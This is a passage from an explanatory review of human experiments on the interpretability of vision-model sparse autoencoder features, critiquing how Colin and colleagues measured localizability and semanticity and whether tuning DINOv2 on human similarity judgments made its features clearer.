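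Colin and colleagues chose to test more features rather than collect more responses for each one. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, they simulated smaller versions of the experiment and checked how much the model's overall score varied. The standard deviation was 0.014 with 30 neurons, and 0.028 with all 80 neurons but only one image and three trials for each. With 60 neurons it was only 0.006, but this understates the variation because the 60 came from the same 80 that defined the target score. The design suits comparisons between models, but an individual feature's score may be based on very few responses.

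Each trial explains the feature in three ways:

- a synthetic image, generated by a method called MACO to activate the feature as strongly as possible
- nine natural images that strongly activate it
- a heatmap for each of the nine, showing where the feature fires

The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records the feature's activation each time. Regions that tend to be visible when the activation is high get high values. Participants' answers are scored against a heatmap of the new image, which they don't see. This heatmap is smoothed so that a near miss isn't scored as a complete miss.

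### How a click becomes a score

The raw value at the clicked pixel would be hard to compare across features, because some heatmaps have a few intense pixels and others have moderate values everywhere. The score therefore uses ranks. Let q be the fraction of pixels whose value is no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let p be the same fraction for the heatmap's mean value. Then:

- if q is less than p, score = 0.5 × q/p
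- otherwise, score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (q − p)/(1 − p)

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, a click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the coldest pixel scores close to 0.

Suppose one feature fires only on a dog's nose. A few very high values pull the mean above most of the pixels, so p might be 0.90. Another feature fires to varying degrees over the whole scene, and half the pixels lie below the mean, so p is 0.50. The same ranks then give very different scores:

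| Click | Focal heatmap (p = 0.90) | Diffuse heatmap (p = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 80th percentile | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 45th percentile | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average over random clicks | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A click at the 80th percentile on the focal map misses the nose and scores below 0.5, while a click at the same percentile on the diffuse map is well above the mean.

The last row follows from the formula. If someone clicks uniformly at random and few pixels share the same value, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It falls below p with probability p, and those clicks score between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average. It falls above p with probability 1 − p, and those clicks score 0.75 on average. The overall average is

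0.25p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.5p

A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking at mean activation, although Colin and colleagues describe it as chance level. Random clicking averages 0.5 only when p is 0.5. Focal heatmaps have a larger p, so random clicks score lower on them. The medians the team reports are affected similarly. The median random click scores 0.28 on the focal map above and 0.50 on the diffuse one.

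Random clicking scores lower on focal features than on diffuse ones, which affects any comparison between a model with focal features and one with diffuse features. A score of 0.60 is 0.30 above random clicking on the focal map but only 0.10 above it on the diffuse map. Random clicking therefore can't explain a higher score for the model with focal features. If anything, the scale understates how much participants have learned about that model's features.

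### Clicking on the main object

Someone who has learned nothing from the examples will probably click on the most prominent object rather than at random, and features chosen for their importance in classifying an image will often fire there. Colin and colleagues argue that participants must rely on understanding because there is no distractor to exploit. Without a distractor, participants can't answer by elimination, but they can still guess sensibly by choosing the most prominent object.

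In an idealised case, a feature fires over an entire object, the object fills 30 percent of the image, and every pixel on it is above the mean, so p is 0.70. A person who clicks anywhere on the object gets a q between 0.70 and 1, and scores 0.75 on average. Random clicking over the whole image would score 0.40. The six models' median scores lie between 0.71 and 0.86, so guessing the object could in principle account for much of these scores.

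Real features are more varied, and the strategy would fail for many of them. Most clicks on a dog would miss a feature that fires only on its collar, and all of them would miss one that fires on the grass. The instructions also warn participants that the feature need not concern the main object. Asking a separate group to click on the same images without seeing any explanation would show how well guessing works, but neither paper reports such a condition.

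An earlier experiment suggests that the missing baseline could be substantial. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. A square covered a different part of each copy, and participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more. They were right about 67 percent of the time with reference images and 60 percent without any. People who knew nothing about the unit therefore achieved more than half of the advantage over chance. The team also calculated that always choosing the copy with the main object least covered would be right 63 percent of the time.

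These percentages can't be converted into localizability scores, because the tasks and networks differ, but they make it unsafe to read a localizability score of 0.80 as the amount people have learned from the explanations. Using the same 559 images for every model helps with comparisons, since no model gets images with more obvious objects. But guessing still succeeds more often for a model whose important features cover whole objects than for one whose features fire on small parts or backgrounds.

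### Semanticity: saying what a feature represents

In the second test of the six-model comparison, participants see the same three kinds of explanation, write a short description of the feature, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The test uses written descriptions because a person might be able to point to a feature without being able to name it, or might give it a name too vague to locate it.

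Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. Colin and colleagues cut a 96-by-96-pixel square around the heatmap's peak from each of the nine examples. They embedded the squares and the description with CLIP and averaged the nine cosine similarities. Cropping helps distinguish a feature from the object it belongs to. In one of their examples, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 against the full images, but the more specific description scores higher against the crops, at 0.29 compared with 0.261.

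Scores could run to 1, but they range from about 0.13 to 0.35. A description paired with images from a different feature scores 0.19 on average, which is the chance level. The six models' medians all fall between 0.25 and 0.28. A difference of 0.02 between models is not negligible, because it is about a quarter of the distance between the best median and chance.

Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. The team embedded the descriptions with a language model, MPNet, and averaged the cosine similarities between all pairs of descriptions of the same feature. This requires several descriptions per feature, so for each model they sampled about 300 features, spread evenly from the least to the most localizable, and ran roughly 900 trials.

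Either measure can be high when the description is wrong. If three people write "dog" for a feature that fires on collars, they agree perfectly. The crops should lower the plausibility of "dog", but perhaps not by much if each crop also contains fur. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a feature can correlate with a concept because of background or co-occurrence without encoding it, so even a description that fits consistently can be wrong.

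The confidence ratings are meant to help separate two kinds of failure. Low confidence and low agreement suggest the feature is ambiguous, while high confidence and low plausibility suggest people have misread it. But confidence is a poor substitute for either measure, because across the six models its rank correlation was only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

### How stable the scores are

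Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people for the six-model comparison. They analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who got at least four of six practice trials right, answered all four attention checks correctly and finished in a normal time. The scores therefore come from attentive people who had already shown they could do the task.

The RISE heatmaps used to score people's clicks may be inaccurate, because they only estimate where a feature fires. To check them, the team made new heatmaps with HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between the visible parts of an image and the feature's activation. The two methods mostly agreed about where a feature was strongest. When the team scored the peak of each HSIC map as if it were a click on the RISE map, the median score was between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the model.

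Rescoring the participants' clicks with HSIC heatmaps made more difference, lowering every model's score by between 6 and 14 points. The small supervised ViT dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, and the base-size supervised ViT's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models (p = 0.11). Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order survives. This is fair for the top and bottom of the list, but close comparisons between models depend on the choice of heatmap. Some of the fall was to be expected, because participants had learned each feature from RISE heatmaps and then had their clicks scored against HSIC ones.

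The SAE is another possible source of error, because a second training run finds a partly different dictionary. When the team kept only the features with a close counterpart in the second dictionary, no model's score changed by more than 3.3 points, and only CLIP and DINOv3, which had been almost tied, swapped places. This suggests that the results don't depend on unstable features. But nobody tested people on the second SAE's features, so the check doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. The SAE's reconstruction quality doesn't explain the scores either, since it was nearly identical for the two supervised models, whose localizability differed by 5.7 points.

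The main concern with the plausibility scores is that CLIP is both the judge and one of the models being tested. To check this, the team rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other models that handle images and text. The rank correlations with the original scores were 0.74 to 0.94 according to the paper's text, but 0.70 to 0.91 according to its table. The base-size supervised ViT still scored higher than the four foundation models, and SigLIP still came last. CLIP scored highest of the four foundation models when it was the judge, but fell well behind DINOv2 and DINOv3 when the judge was a model called BLIP. Changing the crop size didn't change the order of the models.

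Localizability also correlated with semanticity across the six models, at 0.84 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Colin and colleagues take this to suggest that both tests measure a stable property of the models, since pointing and writing are such different tasks. But the tests are less independent than they look, because both use RISE heatmaps to teach participants about the feature. The heatmaps also determine which clicks count as correct and where the crops are taken. If RISE works badly for a model, that model could score lower on both tests even if its features are easy to understand.

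### Understanding a feature and understanding a decision

In the workshop paper, Colin and colleagues distinguish between understanding the computations behind a model's decision and understanding the individual elements those computations use. Their experiments test only whether people understand the elements. Choosing features by importance ensures that they matter to the classifier, but participants never learn how much each one contributes or how they combine.

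Suppose the three most important features for a "traffic light" prediction respond to round lamps, dark casings and poles. A participant could find and name all three without knowing whether the classifier would still predict "traffic light" if the pole were missing, or if the image showed a lamp on a dark wall. The prediction also depends on many features outside the top three, since up to 38 SAE features can be active on every patch.

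To test whether people understand a model's decisions, researchers could show them the important features, alter the image, and ask what the model will now predict. The 2021 experiment with covered photographs was similar in that participants had to predict the effect of a change to the image, but only on a single unit. High localizability and semanticity might make people better at predicting the model's decisions, but neither score measures that ability.

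## The same model before and after alignment

Only one published experiment seems to have tested whether people find a vision model's features easier to understand after similarity alignment than before it. In a 2026 workshop paper, Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a copy tuned on NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgments. People located the tuned copy's features much more accurately than the original's. This is strong evidence that the two networks differ, but weaker evidence that the human judgments caused the difference, because tuning changes several things at once.

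Re-Align (2026), a workshop at the large machine-learning conference ICLR, shifted its focus from how to measure alignment to what one can conclude from observing it. Deciding what to conclude is also the main difficulty with this experiment.

### Design

The team compared DINOv2, aligned DINOv2 and DINOv3. They included DINOv3 as a strong baseline because they expected its features to be better than DINOv2's. DINOv3 has not been tuned on human judgments, but its training favours spatially local features, which people might find easier to interpret.

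They ran the click test described earlier on each model's features, with 1,677 trials per model on the same 559 images. They recruited 162 people and analysed the responses of the 119 who passed the practice and attention checks, with about 42 trials per person.

They analysed the scores with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that predicts each click's score from the vision model and the feature's importance rank (first, second or third). The regression also gives each image and each participant its own baseline, so that an image in which everything is easy to find, or an unusually careful participant, doesn't make a particular vision model look better. When comparing pairs of vision models, they applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test several pairs at once.

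### Results

| | DINOv2 | Aligned DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median localizability | 71.2 | 86.8 | 78.1 |
| Agreement with NIGHTS (%) | 86.8 | 95.5 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 84 | 77 | 83.9 |

Localizability differed significantly between the models (F(2, 3713.8) = 74.09, p < 0.001). Aligned DINOv2 scored significantly higher than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other.

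On this scale, a click scores 50 if it lands on a pixel at the heatmap's mean value and 100 if it lands on the hottest pixel. The median click improved substantially, from 42 percent of the way up from the mean for DINOv2 to 74 percent for the aligned model, counted in ranks. If 70 percent of a heatmap's pixels are at or below the mean, the median click moved from the top 17 percent of the image to the top 8 percent.

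The 8.7-point gap between aligned DINOv2 and DINOv3 is significant, but the 6.9-point gap between DINOv3 and DINOv2 is not. The gaps in the table are between medians, whereas the regression compares means. The group's later study found that localizability scores are not normally distributed for any model, so the means may be closer together than the medians. The workshop paper reports neither the means nor confidence intervals, so it is hard to know how large the tested differences were.

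Colin and colleagues call the result a trend in their abstract and point out that localizability rises with agreement on NIGHTS across the three models. Three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The sizes of the increases don't fit a simple relationship either. Between DINOv2 and DINOv3, agreement rises by 1 point and median localizability by 6.9. Between DINOv3 and aligned DINOv2, agreement rises by 7.7 points and localizability by only 8.7. If DINOv3 is easier to interpret than DINOv2, the cause is probably something other than its agreement with NIGHTS. The case for an effect of alignment therefore rests on the comparison between DINOv2 and its aligned version.

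A feature's importance rank also affected the scores (F(2, 3818.0) = 15.68, p < 0.001). This doesn't show that the models differ mostly in their most important features, although the team interprets it as weak but consistent evidence that they do. If every model scored 5 points higher on its top feature than on its third, rank would have an effect even though the gaps between models were the same at every rank. Evidence that the gaps are larger for top features would require an interaction between model and rank, and the team reports none.

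### Simpler features and a less accurate classifier

The team also looked at the features directly. The aligned model's features seemed to respond to smaller regions and depend less on the rest of the scene than those of the other two models, including DINOv3. The heatmaps for a given feature marked similar, confined regions across images. The synthetic images that most strongly activate its features looked less visually rich.

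To illustrate this, the team shows the top feature for six randomly chosen images and one complete trial from each model. They report no measurements of how confined or rich the features are, and no ratings by people who didn't know which model a feature came from. The observation is still useful because it suggests a less flattering reason for the higher scores, which is that people may have understood more of each feature partly because it contained less. A feature that responds to any dark, round spot is easier to find than one that responds to a dog's face seen from the side, but it reveals less about how the model recognises dogs.

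Tuning also reduced ImageNet accuracy from 84 to 77 percent, so the classifier made about 44 percent more mistakes. This drop is larger than any Sundaram and colleagues measured for DINOv2 on seven other natural image datasets, where average accuracy fell from 86.6 to 84.6 percent.

Colin and colleagues consider the more confined features a plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy, presumably because an object's surroundings help a classifier identify it. But on their project page, Sundaram and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS tuning makes it harder to distinguish categories that look alike. In that case, most of the new errors should fall among groups such as ImageNet's many dog breeds, rather than on objects that are hard to recognise without their surroundings. Accuracy for each class would help to decide between the two explanations, but the workshop paper gives only the overall figure.

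### What the comparison controls for

Comparing a model with a tuned copy of itself rules out many other explanations for a difference in interpretability. Both versions of DINOv2 have the same architecture, patch size and pretraining. DINOv2 and CLIP differ in their training images, their objectives and their use of captions, any of which might affect how understandable their features are. If the aligned copy of DINOv2 has clearer features, the cause must be the tuning or how the team extracted and selected the features afterwards.

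Tuning involves more than human judgments, though. The network takes thousands of additional training steps, sees a new set of images and has to satisfy a new loss function. To find out whether the human answers matter, one would have to tune other copies of DINOv2 in ways that keep some of these ingredients and drop others:

| Additional copy of DINOv2 | Shared with the aligned copy | Conclusion if its features were just as easy to locate |
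|---|---|---|
| Tuned on NIGHTS with the human answers shuffled | Images, loss, number of steps | What people answered doesn't matter |
| Trained further on NIGHTS images with DINOv2's original objective | Images | Seeing these images is enough |
| Tuned on triplets made from ImageNet class labels | Loss, number of triplets | Similarity judgments by people are unnecessary |
| Tuned on BAPPS, the judgments about blur and noise | Loss, human answers | The kind of similarity people judge doesn't matter |

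The team tested none of these, and some of the rival explanations are quite plausible. Each NIGHTS prompt names a single category, so many of the generated images probably show one prominent object. Further training on them might shift a network's features towards objects whatever the labels were. The loss also forces the network to detect small differences between near-identical images, such as the direction of a teapot's spout. This would happen to some extent even with shuffled answers, because the network could only fit them by telling the images apart.

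Most of these controls would be practical, since Sundaram and colleagues have already tuned models on equal numbers of triplets from NIGHTS, BAPPS, THINGS and ImageNet classes, using the same settings each time. On several classification datasets, DINO often kept more of its accuracy after tuning on BAPPS or ImageNet triplets than after tuning on NIGHTS. The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on what the triplets contain, not only on the method. The controls could test whether localizability also depends on the triplets or rises after almost any tuning with this loss.

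Sundaram and colleagues also partly checked whether accuracy fell because the generated images used in tuning were new to the models. They tuned SynCLR, which had already learned from generated images, and it still lost accuracy on six of the seven sets of natural images. They concluded that the judgments were responsible. The result makes novelty a less likely cause, but it can't separate the effect of the judgments from that of the additional training. Testing SynCLR's features before and after tuning would also help show how tuning affects their interpretability.

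Researchers could also test the model at several points during tuning. Sundaram and colleagues trained for up to eight passes through the NIGHTS training set in batches of 16, or about 7,000 steps. If localizability rose with agreement and levelled off at the same time, that would be stronger evidence of a link between them. If localizability kept rising after agreement levelled off, the additional training would be the more likely cause.

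Participants received $2.95 each, so paying people to test one more model would cost about $160 at the same recruitment rate. The main expense would be the computing needed to train another sparse autoencoder and generate the explanations.

### How directly the judgments reach the features

The tested sparse autoencoder features come from patch vectors, which the tuning loss may never act on directly. Sundaram and colleagues normally apply the loss to the CLS token alone, and use a version that includes averaged patch vectors only for segmentation and depth. Colin and colleagues do not specify which version their aligned model was tuned with.

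The difference matters because of how a vision transformer's last layer works. The layer computes each output vector, whether for a patch or for the CLS token, from the vectors that entered it, so the final patch vectors play no part in computing the final CLS token. If the loss depends only on the CLS token, changing the final patch vectors alone would not affect it. They change during tuning only because the layer computes them with the same weights as the CLS token and because earlier layers change too.

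In their later studies, the team took features from the last layer of the DINO models. If they did the same here, and if the tuning used only the CLS token, the clearer patch features would be a by-product, because the training would not have rewarded the network for making those features resemble human concepts. People would still benefit from them, but it would be more important to know whether other kinds of tuning also make patch features clearer.

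### Different features in each version

The comparison uses the same network before and after tuning, but different features. The team trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and tested the features that mattered most to that model's classifier. They didn't compare individual DINOv2 features with their counterparts in the tuned copy. The median could have risen because individual features became clearer, or because the classifier came to rely on other features that were already clear.

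Researchers could separate these possibilities by matching features across the two dictionaries. Because the tuned network started as a copy of the original, many of its features may have a close counterpart in the original's dictionary. Testing people on the matched pairs would show whether a given feature had become easier to locate, and testing them on the unmatched features would show whether tuning had added clear features or removed obscure ones.

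The autoencoders might also differ in quality. Colin and colleagues later reported that DINOv2's autoencoder accounted for 80 percent of the variance in the model's activations, and that 84 percent of its features had a counterpart when the autoencoder was trained a second time. For DINOv3, the figures were 82 and 51 percent. The researchers published neither figure for aligned DINOv2. If tuning makes the activations less varied, a dictionary of the same size may describe them more cleanly, and some of the gain would then depend on the dictionary size.

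The drop in accuracy also complicates the selection of features, because the team chose them by their contribution to the predicted class, even when the prediction was wrong. If the 559 images were about as hard as ImageNet images overall, the tuned model would have misclassified about 129 of them and the original about 89. The features behind a wrong prediction may be harder or easier to locate than those behind a correct one, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Repeating the analysis on only the images that both classifiers got right would require no new data.

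Guessing that a feature fires on the main object may also have worked better for the tuned copy. This would happen if tuning on NIGHTS concentrated DINOv2's features on the foreground, which influences DreamSim more than the background does. The team had the impression that the aligned features respond to small regions, which is evidence against this explanation, at least where those regions are only parts of an object. Without a baseline for such guesses, we can't tell how much of the 15.6-point gain comes from them.

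An inaccurate heatmap method is less likely to explain the whole gain. In the six-model study, switching from RISE to HSIC heatmaps lowered DINOv2's score by 6.1 points and DINOv3's by 7.2, and the largest drop for any model was 13.6. If aligned DINOv2 had dropped by 13.6 points, it would have scored 73.2, still well above unaligned DINOv2's 65.1 but only slightly above DINOv3's 70.9. Its lead over unaligned DINOv2 is therefore fairly robust to this kind of error, but its lead over DINOv3 is less so.

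### One tuned network

The very small p-value shows that the difference between these particular networks is unlikely to be due to which trials people happened to see. But only one network was tuned, so the result doesn't establish that tuning on NIGHTS generally has this effect. A second tuning run with the triplets in a different order might produce features that are easier or harder to locate, and nobody has measured how much the runs vary.

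Sundaram and colleagues have released their tuned models and the code for tuning more, so researchers could run the same test on CLIP, OpenCLIP and the original DINO before and after tuning. If localizability rose in all of them, the result would be hard to attribute to a peculiarity of DINOv2 or to a lucky run. The controls would still be necessary, because additional training could affect every model in the same way.

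In an appendix, Colin and colleagues list three restrictions: they studied only fine-grained similarity, only the DINO family, and interpretability only as the ability to locate a feature. They call the work a first step and leave open whether the effect extends further. They don't mention the lack of a control for tuning itself, and they conclude without qualification that alignment "significantly improves the interpretability of the representation". A more cautious conclusion is that one network tuned on NIGHTS had features that people could locate more accurately. The restriction to locating features matters more than usual here, because features that look less rich could be easy to point to but hard to name.

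### Follow-up work

The same group has published two follow-ups, but neither tests a tuned model. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, compares six untuned models, although its title suggests another before-and-after test. Using responses from 228 people, it finds that agreement with NIGHTS does not predict localizability. This doesn't contradict the workshop result, because the six models agree with NIGHTS between 83.5 and 87.8 percent of the time, well below the 95.5 percent that DINOv2 reached after tuning.

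The abstract also gives chance agreement on NIGHTS as 33 percent instead of 50. With chance at 50 percent, DINOv2 was 74 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement before tuning and 91 percent afterwards. With chance at 33 percent, the figures would be 80 and 93 percent.

In the longer six-model study, median localizability is 71.0 for DINOv2 and 79.6 for DINOv3, close to the 71.2 and 78.1 in the workshop paper. The same group used the same test and may have reused some of the responses, so this is not an independent replication. For the longer study, Colin and colleagues left out features that fire on more than 10 percent of patches, and DINOv2's score barely changed, so such features probably don't explain why DINOv2 scored so much lower than its tuned copy. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated the connection between similarity alignment and feature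 interpretability, although three of the four authors had tested it in the workshop paper.

No other group appears to have replicated the work or published a test of whether people can understand the features of gLocal or AligNet models. Testing an AligNet version of DINOv2 would be much more informative than testing a gLocal model, because gLocal leaves the features inside the network unchanged. The AligNet version agrees with people more than the original does mainly on broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, on judgments about small image distortions, AligNet slightly improved most models' agreement with people but made no significant difference to DINOv2's.

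The AligNet and NIGHTS versions of DINOv2 start from the same network but are aligned with different kinds of human judgments. If only one of them had clearer features than the original, additional training alone probably would not explain the improvement, though the two methods also differ in their loss functions and amount of training. If both had clearer features, the shuffled-answer control would be needed to test whether the human judgments contributed.

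## Comparisons across models that differ in alignment

Only one tuned model has been tested, so the rest of the human evidence comes from models not tuned on similarity judgments. Because these models were built differently, they agree with people's judgments to different degrees, and researchers can check whether those that agree more also have features that are easier to understand. Such comparisons cover more kinds of model than the before-and-after experiment but control for much less. In the most relevant comparison, interpretability did not rise with agreement on fine-grained similarity, the kind the tuned DINOv2 had learned. It did seem to rise with agreement on coarse-grained similarity, although the statistical evidence is fragile.

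### Nine models in 2023

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied nine networks to see whether more human-like networks are also more interpretable. Earlier work had found that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. If this is because the models rely on the same visual cues as people, their units should be easier to understand.

The nine networks differed in size, architecture, training data and resistance to adversarial attack. About 30 people judged each of the 767 units in the forced-choice test, and 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed all the quality checks. The team measured human likeness with the model-vs-human benchmark, which ranks models by how closely their classifications match people's, so it doesn't measure alignment with human similarity judgments.

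When photographs served as the explanations, interpretability did not depend on human likeness or on ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. With synthetic images, the more accurate models tended to score lower on interpretability.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 stood out. People understood its units significantly better than those of the ordinary version, but only from synthetic images. In an ordinary network, optimising an image to activate a unit can produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person. Adversarial training stops many of these patterns from activating the unit, so the images come out clearer. The network had no such advantage with photographs, so the gain probably came from clearer synthetic images rather than from units that were easier to understand.

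The study by Zimmermann and colleagues is weaker evidence now than it was in 2023. People can partly answer forced-choice questions by elimination, and Colin and colleagues found in a control experiment that this works several percentage points better for some models than for others. Because all nine scores in the Zimmermann study are near 80 percent, a bias of that size could hide a real trend or create a false one. Zimmermann and colleagues also assumed that each feature corresponds to a single unit, though they acknowledged that networks might encode features in other ways.

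### Six models and their scores

In their six-model study, Colin and colleagues used the click and description tests to compare two supervised vision transformers, ViT-S (small) and ViT-B (base), with DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They call the last four "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models trained on very large image collections. The results are based on 13,400 responses from 377 people.

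The table combines the study's scores with accuracy and alignment figures from the group's conference abstract on an earlier stage of the work. Localizability and plausibility are medians, and the last three columns are percentages.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | ImageNet accuracy | NIGHTS agreement | THINGS agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
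| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

The models differed significantly in localizability on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores across groups (H(5) = 118.40, p < 0.001). These differences are small compared with the variation within each model. If the test covered all 10,062 trials, differences between models account for about 1 percent of the variance in the ranks. Some of the remaining variance is noise, because each score comes from one click, but every model also has many clear features and many obscure ones.

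Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. The data fit this, but all four foundation models are base-size, so the comparison depends on a single supervised network, ViT-B. The smaller ViT-S scored less than a point above CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. The way the team selected features may also have favored the supervised models. They chose features by their importance for distinguishing ImageNet classes, the task supervised vision transformers are typically trained on. The supervised models' most important features could therefore be detectors for whole objects, which are relatively easy to find and name.

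### Interpretability and task performance

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of the benchmarks they examined, which included classification and segmentation. They describe performance and interpretability as orthogonal and argue that better performance will not by itself make models interpretable.

The practical advice is reasonable, but six models are too few to show that two properties are unrelated. With six models, a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, must be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The abstract reports a correlation of −0.48 (p = 0.33) between ImageNet accuracy and localizability. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54, which is compatible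 with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for accurate models to be easier to interpret.

### Interpretability and alignment

The same limits apply to alignment, which Colin and colleagues measured in several ways. The table gives the correlations they report across the six models.

| Type of agreement with people | Localizability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Image regions that matter | 0.14 | 0.21 |
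| Fine-grained similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Fine-grained similarity (Levels) | about 0.2 | about 0.3 |
| Class-boundary similarity (Levels) | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Coarse-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Coarse-grained similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first row concerns whether a model bases its decisions on the parts of an image that people attend to. Fel and colleagues trained networks to be more human-like in this way in 2022 and expected this to resolve problems with interpretability. The six-model study doesn't support that expectation, although none of its models had been trained this way. Colin and colleagues point out that a model can use the same parts of an image as people do and still encode them in a way people can't understand.

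Only the two THINGS correlations are significant. For Levels, the correlation with localizability rises steadily from fine-grained to coarse-grained triplets, as one would expect if broad categories are what matter. The correlation with plausibility, however, is higher for class-boundary triplets than for coarse-grained ones. The coarse-grained Levels triplets are the natural check on the THINGS result, since they measure much the same thing with different images. Their correlations are in the same direction as those for THINGS, but the one with localizability could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

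Colin and colleagues infer from these results that a feature is more likely to make sense to people if it groups concepts the way people do. They recommend training on human odd-one-out judgments as a promising way to make models more interpretable. The recommendation depends on coarse-grained alignment being the cause of the difference, which a correlation across trained models can't establish.

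### Checking the THINGS correlation

The study labels its coefficients as Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the models. The published scores are enough to check this. One ranks the models on each measure, takes the difference between each model's two ranks, and squares it:

| Model | Localizability rank | THINGS rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-S | 2 | 3 | 1 |
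| CLIP | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SigLIP | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

For six models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − S/35, where S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here S is 8, so the coefficient is 0.77, not 0.84. A value of 0.84 is impossible because S is always even, so the coefficient can be 0.83 or 0.89 but nothing in between. The −0.41 for NIGHTS is impossible for the same reason, and the correct value is −0.49.

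Both printed values match Pearson's coefficient, and the abstract gives the same numbers as r, the usual symbol for Pearson's. This is most likely a labelling error. The plausibility figure for THINGS has the same problem, since 0.85 is the Pearson value and the rank correlation is again 0.77.

Whether the main result is significant depends on whether rank correlation or Pearson's coefficient is used. Six models can be ordered in 720 ways, and 74 of these would give a rank correlation at least as strong as 0.77 in either direction, so p is about 0.10. The rank correlation would have to reach 0.886 for p to fall below 0.05. Pearson's coefficient is significant (p = 0.04), but its rough confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.98.

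Neither coefficient is clearly better. Rank correlation gives trivial differences as much weight as large ones, and here CLIP and DINOv3 are only 0.1 points apart on localizability, and CLIP and ViT-B only 0.1 apart on THINGS. Swapping the first pair would lower the rank correlation to 0.60, while swapping the second would raise it to 0.89. Such swaps barely change Pearson's coefficient, but it depends on the relationship being roughly linear, which is hard to judge from six points.

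Using ranks also weakens the contrast between alignment and performance. The rank correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy is −0.75, almost as strong as the 0.77 for THINGS. The order of the models alone is therefore about as good evidence that accurate models are harder to interpret as that coarsely aligned ones are easier.

Colin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.85 between THINGS and agreement, the measure of how similarly different people describe a feature. But the correlation calculated from the individual models' scores is only 0.58 (Pearson) or 0.31 (rank), so the reported figure may have been copied by mistake from the plausibility result. If so, only two of the three interpretability measures are strongly associated with THINGS.

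Another problem is that the study reports 33 correlations of interpretability with performance or alignment and mentions no correction for testing so many. Even if none of the relationships were real, one or two of the correlations would be expected to have p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest in common use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0015 here. Even a perfect rank correlation across six models has a p-value of 0.003, so no ranking could have passed. Bonferroni's correction is too severe here because the three interpretability measures largely overlap, but a result with a p-value of 0.04 still needs confirmation from other models.

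### Other differences between the models

Even if the correlation is real, THINGS agreement can't fully explain the differences in localizability between models. CLIP is 7.4 points ahead of DINOv3 on THINGS, but their localizability is almost identical. ViT-B and CLIP are tied on THINGS but differ by 6.3 points in localizability. DINOv3 is 1.4 points above DINOv2 on THINGS but 8.6 points above it in localizability.

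Some other property of the models might raise both scores. For example, training on human-made labels or captions, which reflect how people group things, could bring a model's broad categories closer to people's and also favour features that correspond to things with names. Coarse-grained alignment and interpretability would then rise together without either affecting the other.

*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki et al., 2025) provides some support for the first half of this account. It compares supervised, self-supervised and CLIP models with human judgments about the 1,854 THINGS objects. An algorithm takes two tables of distances between objects, one from people and one from a model, and pairs objects across the tables so that the distances match as closely as possible, without using the objects' names. Pairing the human "dog" with the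 model's "dog" means the two representations match for that particular object, while pairing it with "horse" means they match only at the level of a broader category, animals.

Models trained with labels or captions matched people's broad categories well. Self-supervised models did less well but still better than chance. For individual objects, CLIP models did best, with about 20 percent matched correctly, and self-supervised models were at chance. ("Fine-grained" in that study means telling one object from another, which is a much coarser distinction than those in NIGHTS.)

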